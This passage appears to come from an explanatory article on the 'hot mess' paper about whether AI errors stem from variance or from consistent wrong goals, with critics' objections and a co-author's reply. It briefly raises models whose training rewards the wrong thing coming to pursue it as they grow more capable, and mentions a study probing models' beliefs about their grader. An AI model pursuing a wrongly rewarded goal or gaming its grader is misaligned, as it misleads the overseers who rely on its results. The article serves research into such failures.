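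*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own causes and remedies. If so, developers could not work out what to fix from a single number for error-incoherence.

Another critic pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems reliably over long periods. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the critic was confusing the overall error rate with the share of errors due to variance. Companies try to reduce the error rate, he said, but put no meaningful pressure on the share due to variance. The table above shows how error can fall, from 1 to 0.2, while that share (error-incoherence) rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Sohl-Dickstein also expects smarter models to act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were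 trained to achieve.

The results are limited evidence about wrong goals, because nearly all the tasks had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not rewarded the models for anything seriously different from it. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that bias towards it would come to dominate as models become more capable. Newer models have also since replaced the ones they tested, which were current when they did the research in summer 2025.

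Inconsistent errors do not show that an agent has no goal. In the earlier example, Ortega and colleagues' bounded agent with α = 1 chose the better of two plans 73% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.73 by the formula in the table, although its utility function never changes. A student who has memorised an incorrect formula will get the same wrong answer every time while trying to get the right one, so consistent errors do not show that an agent has the wrong goal. To find out which goal an agent has, if any, researchers would need to change what it believes and see whether its choices change to suit a particular goal, as Højmark and colleagues did with models' beliefs about their grader.
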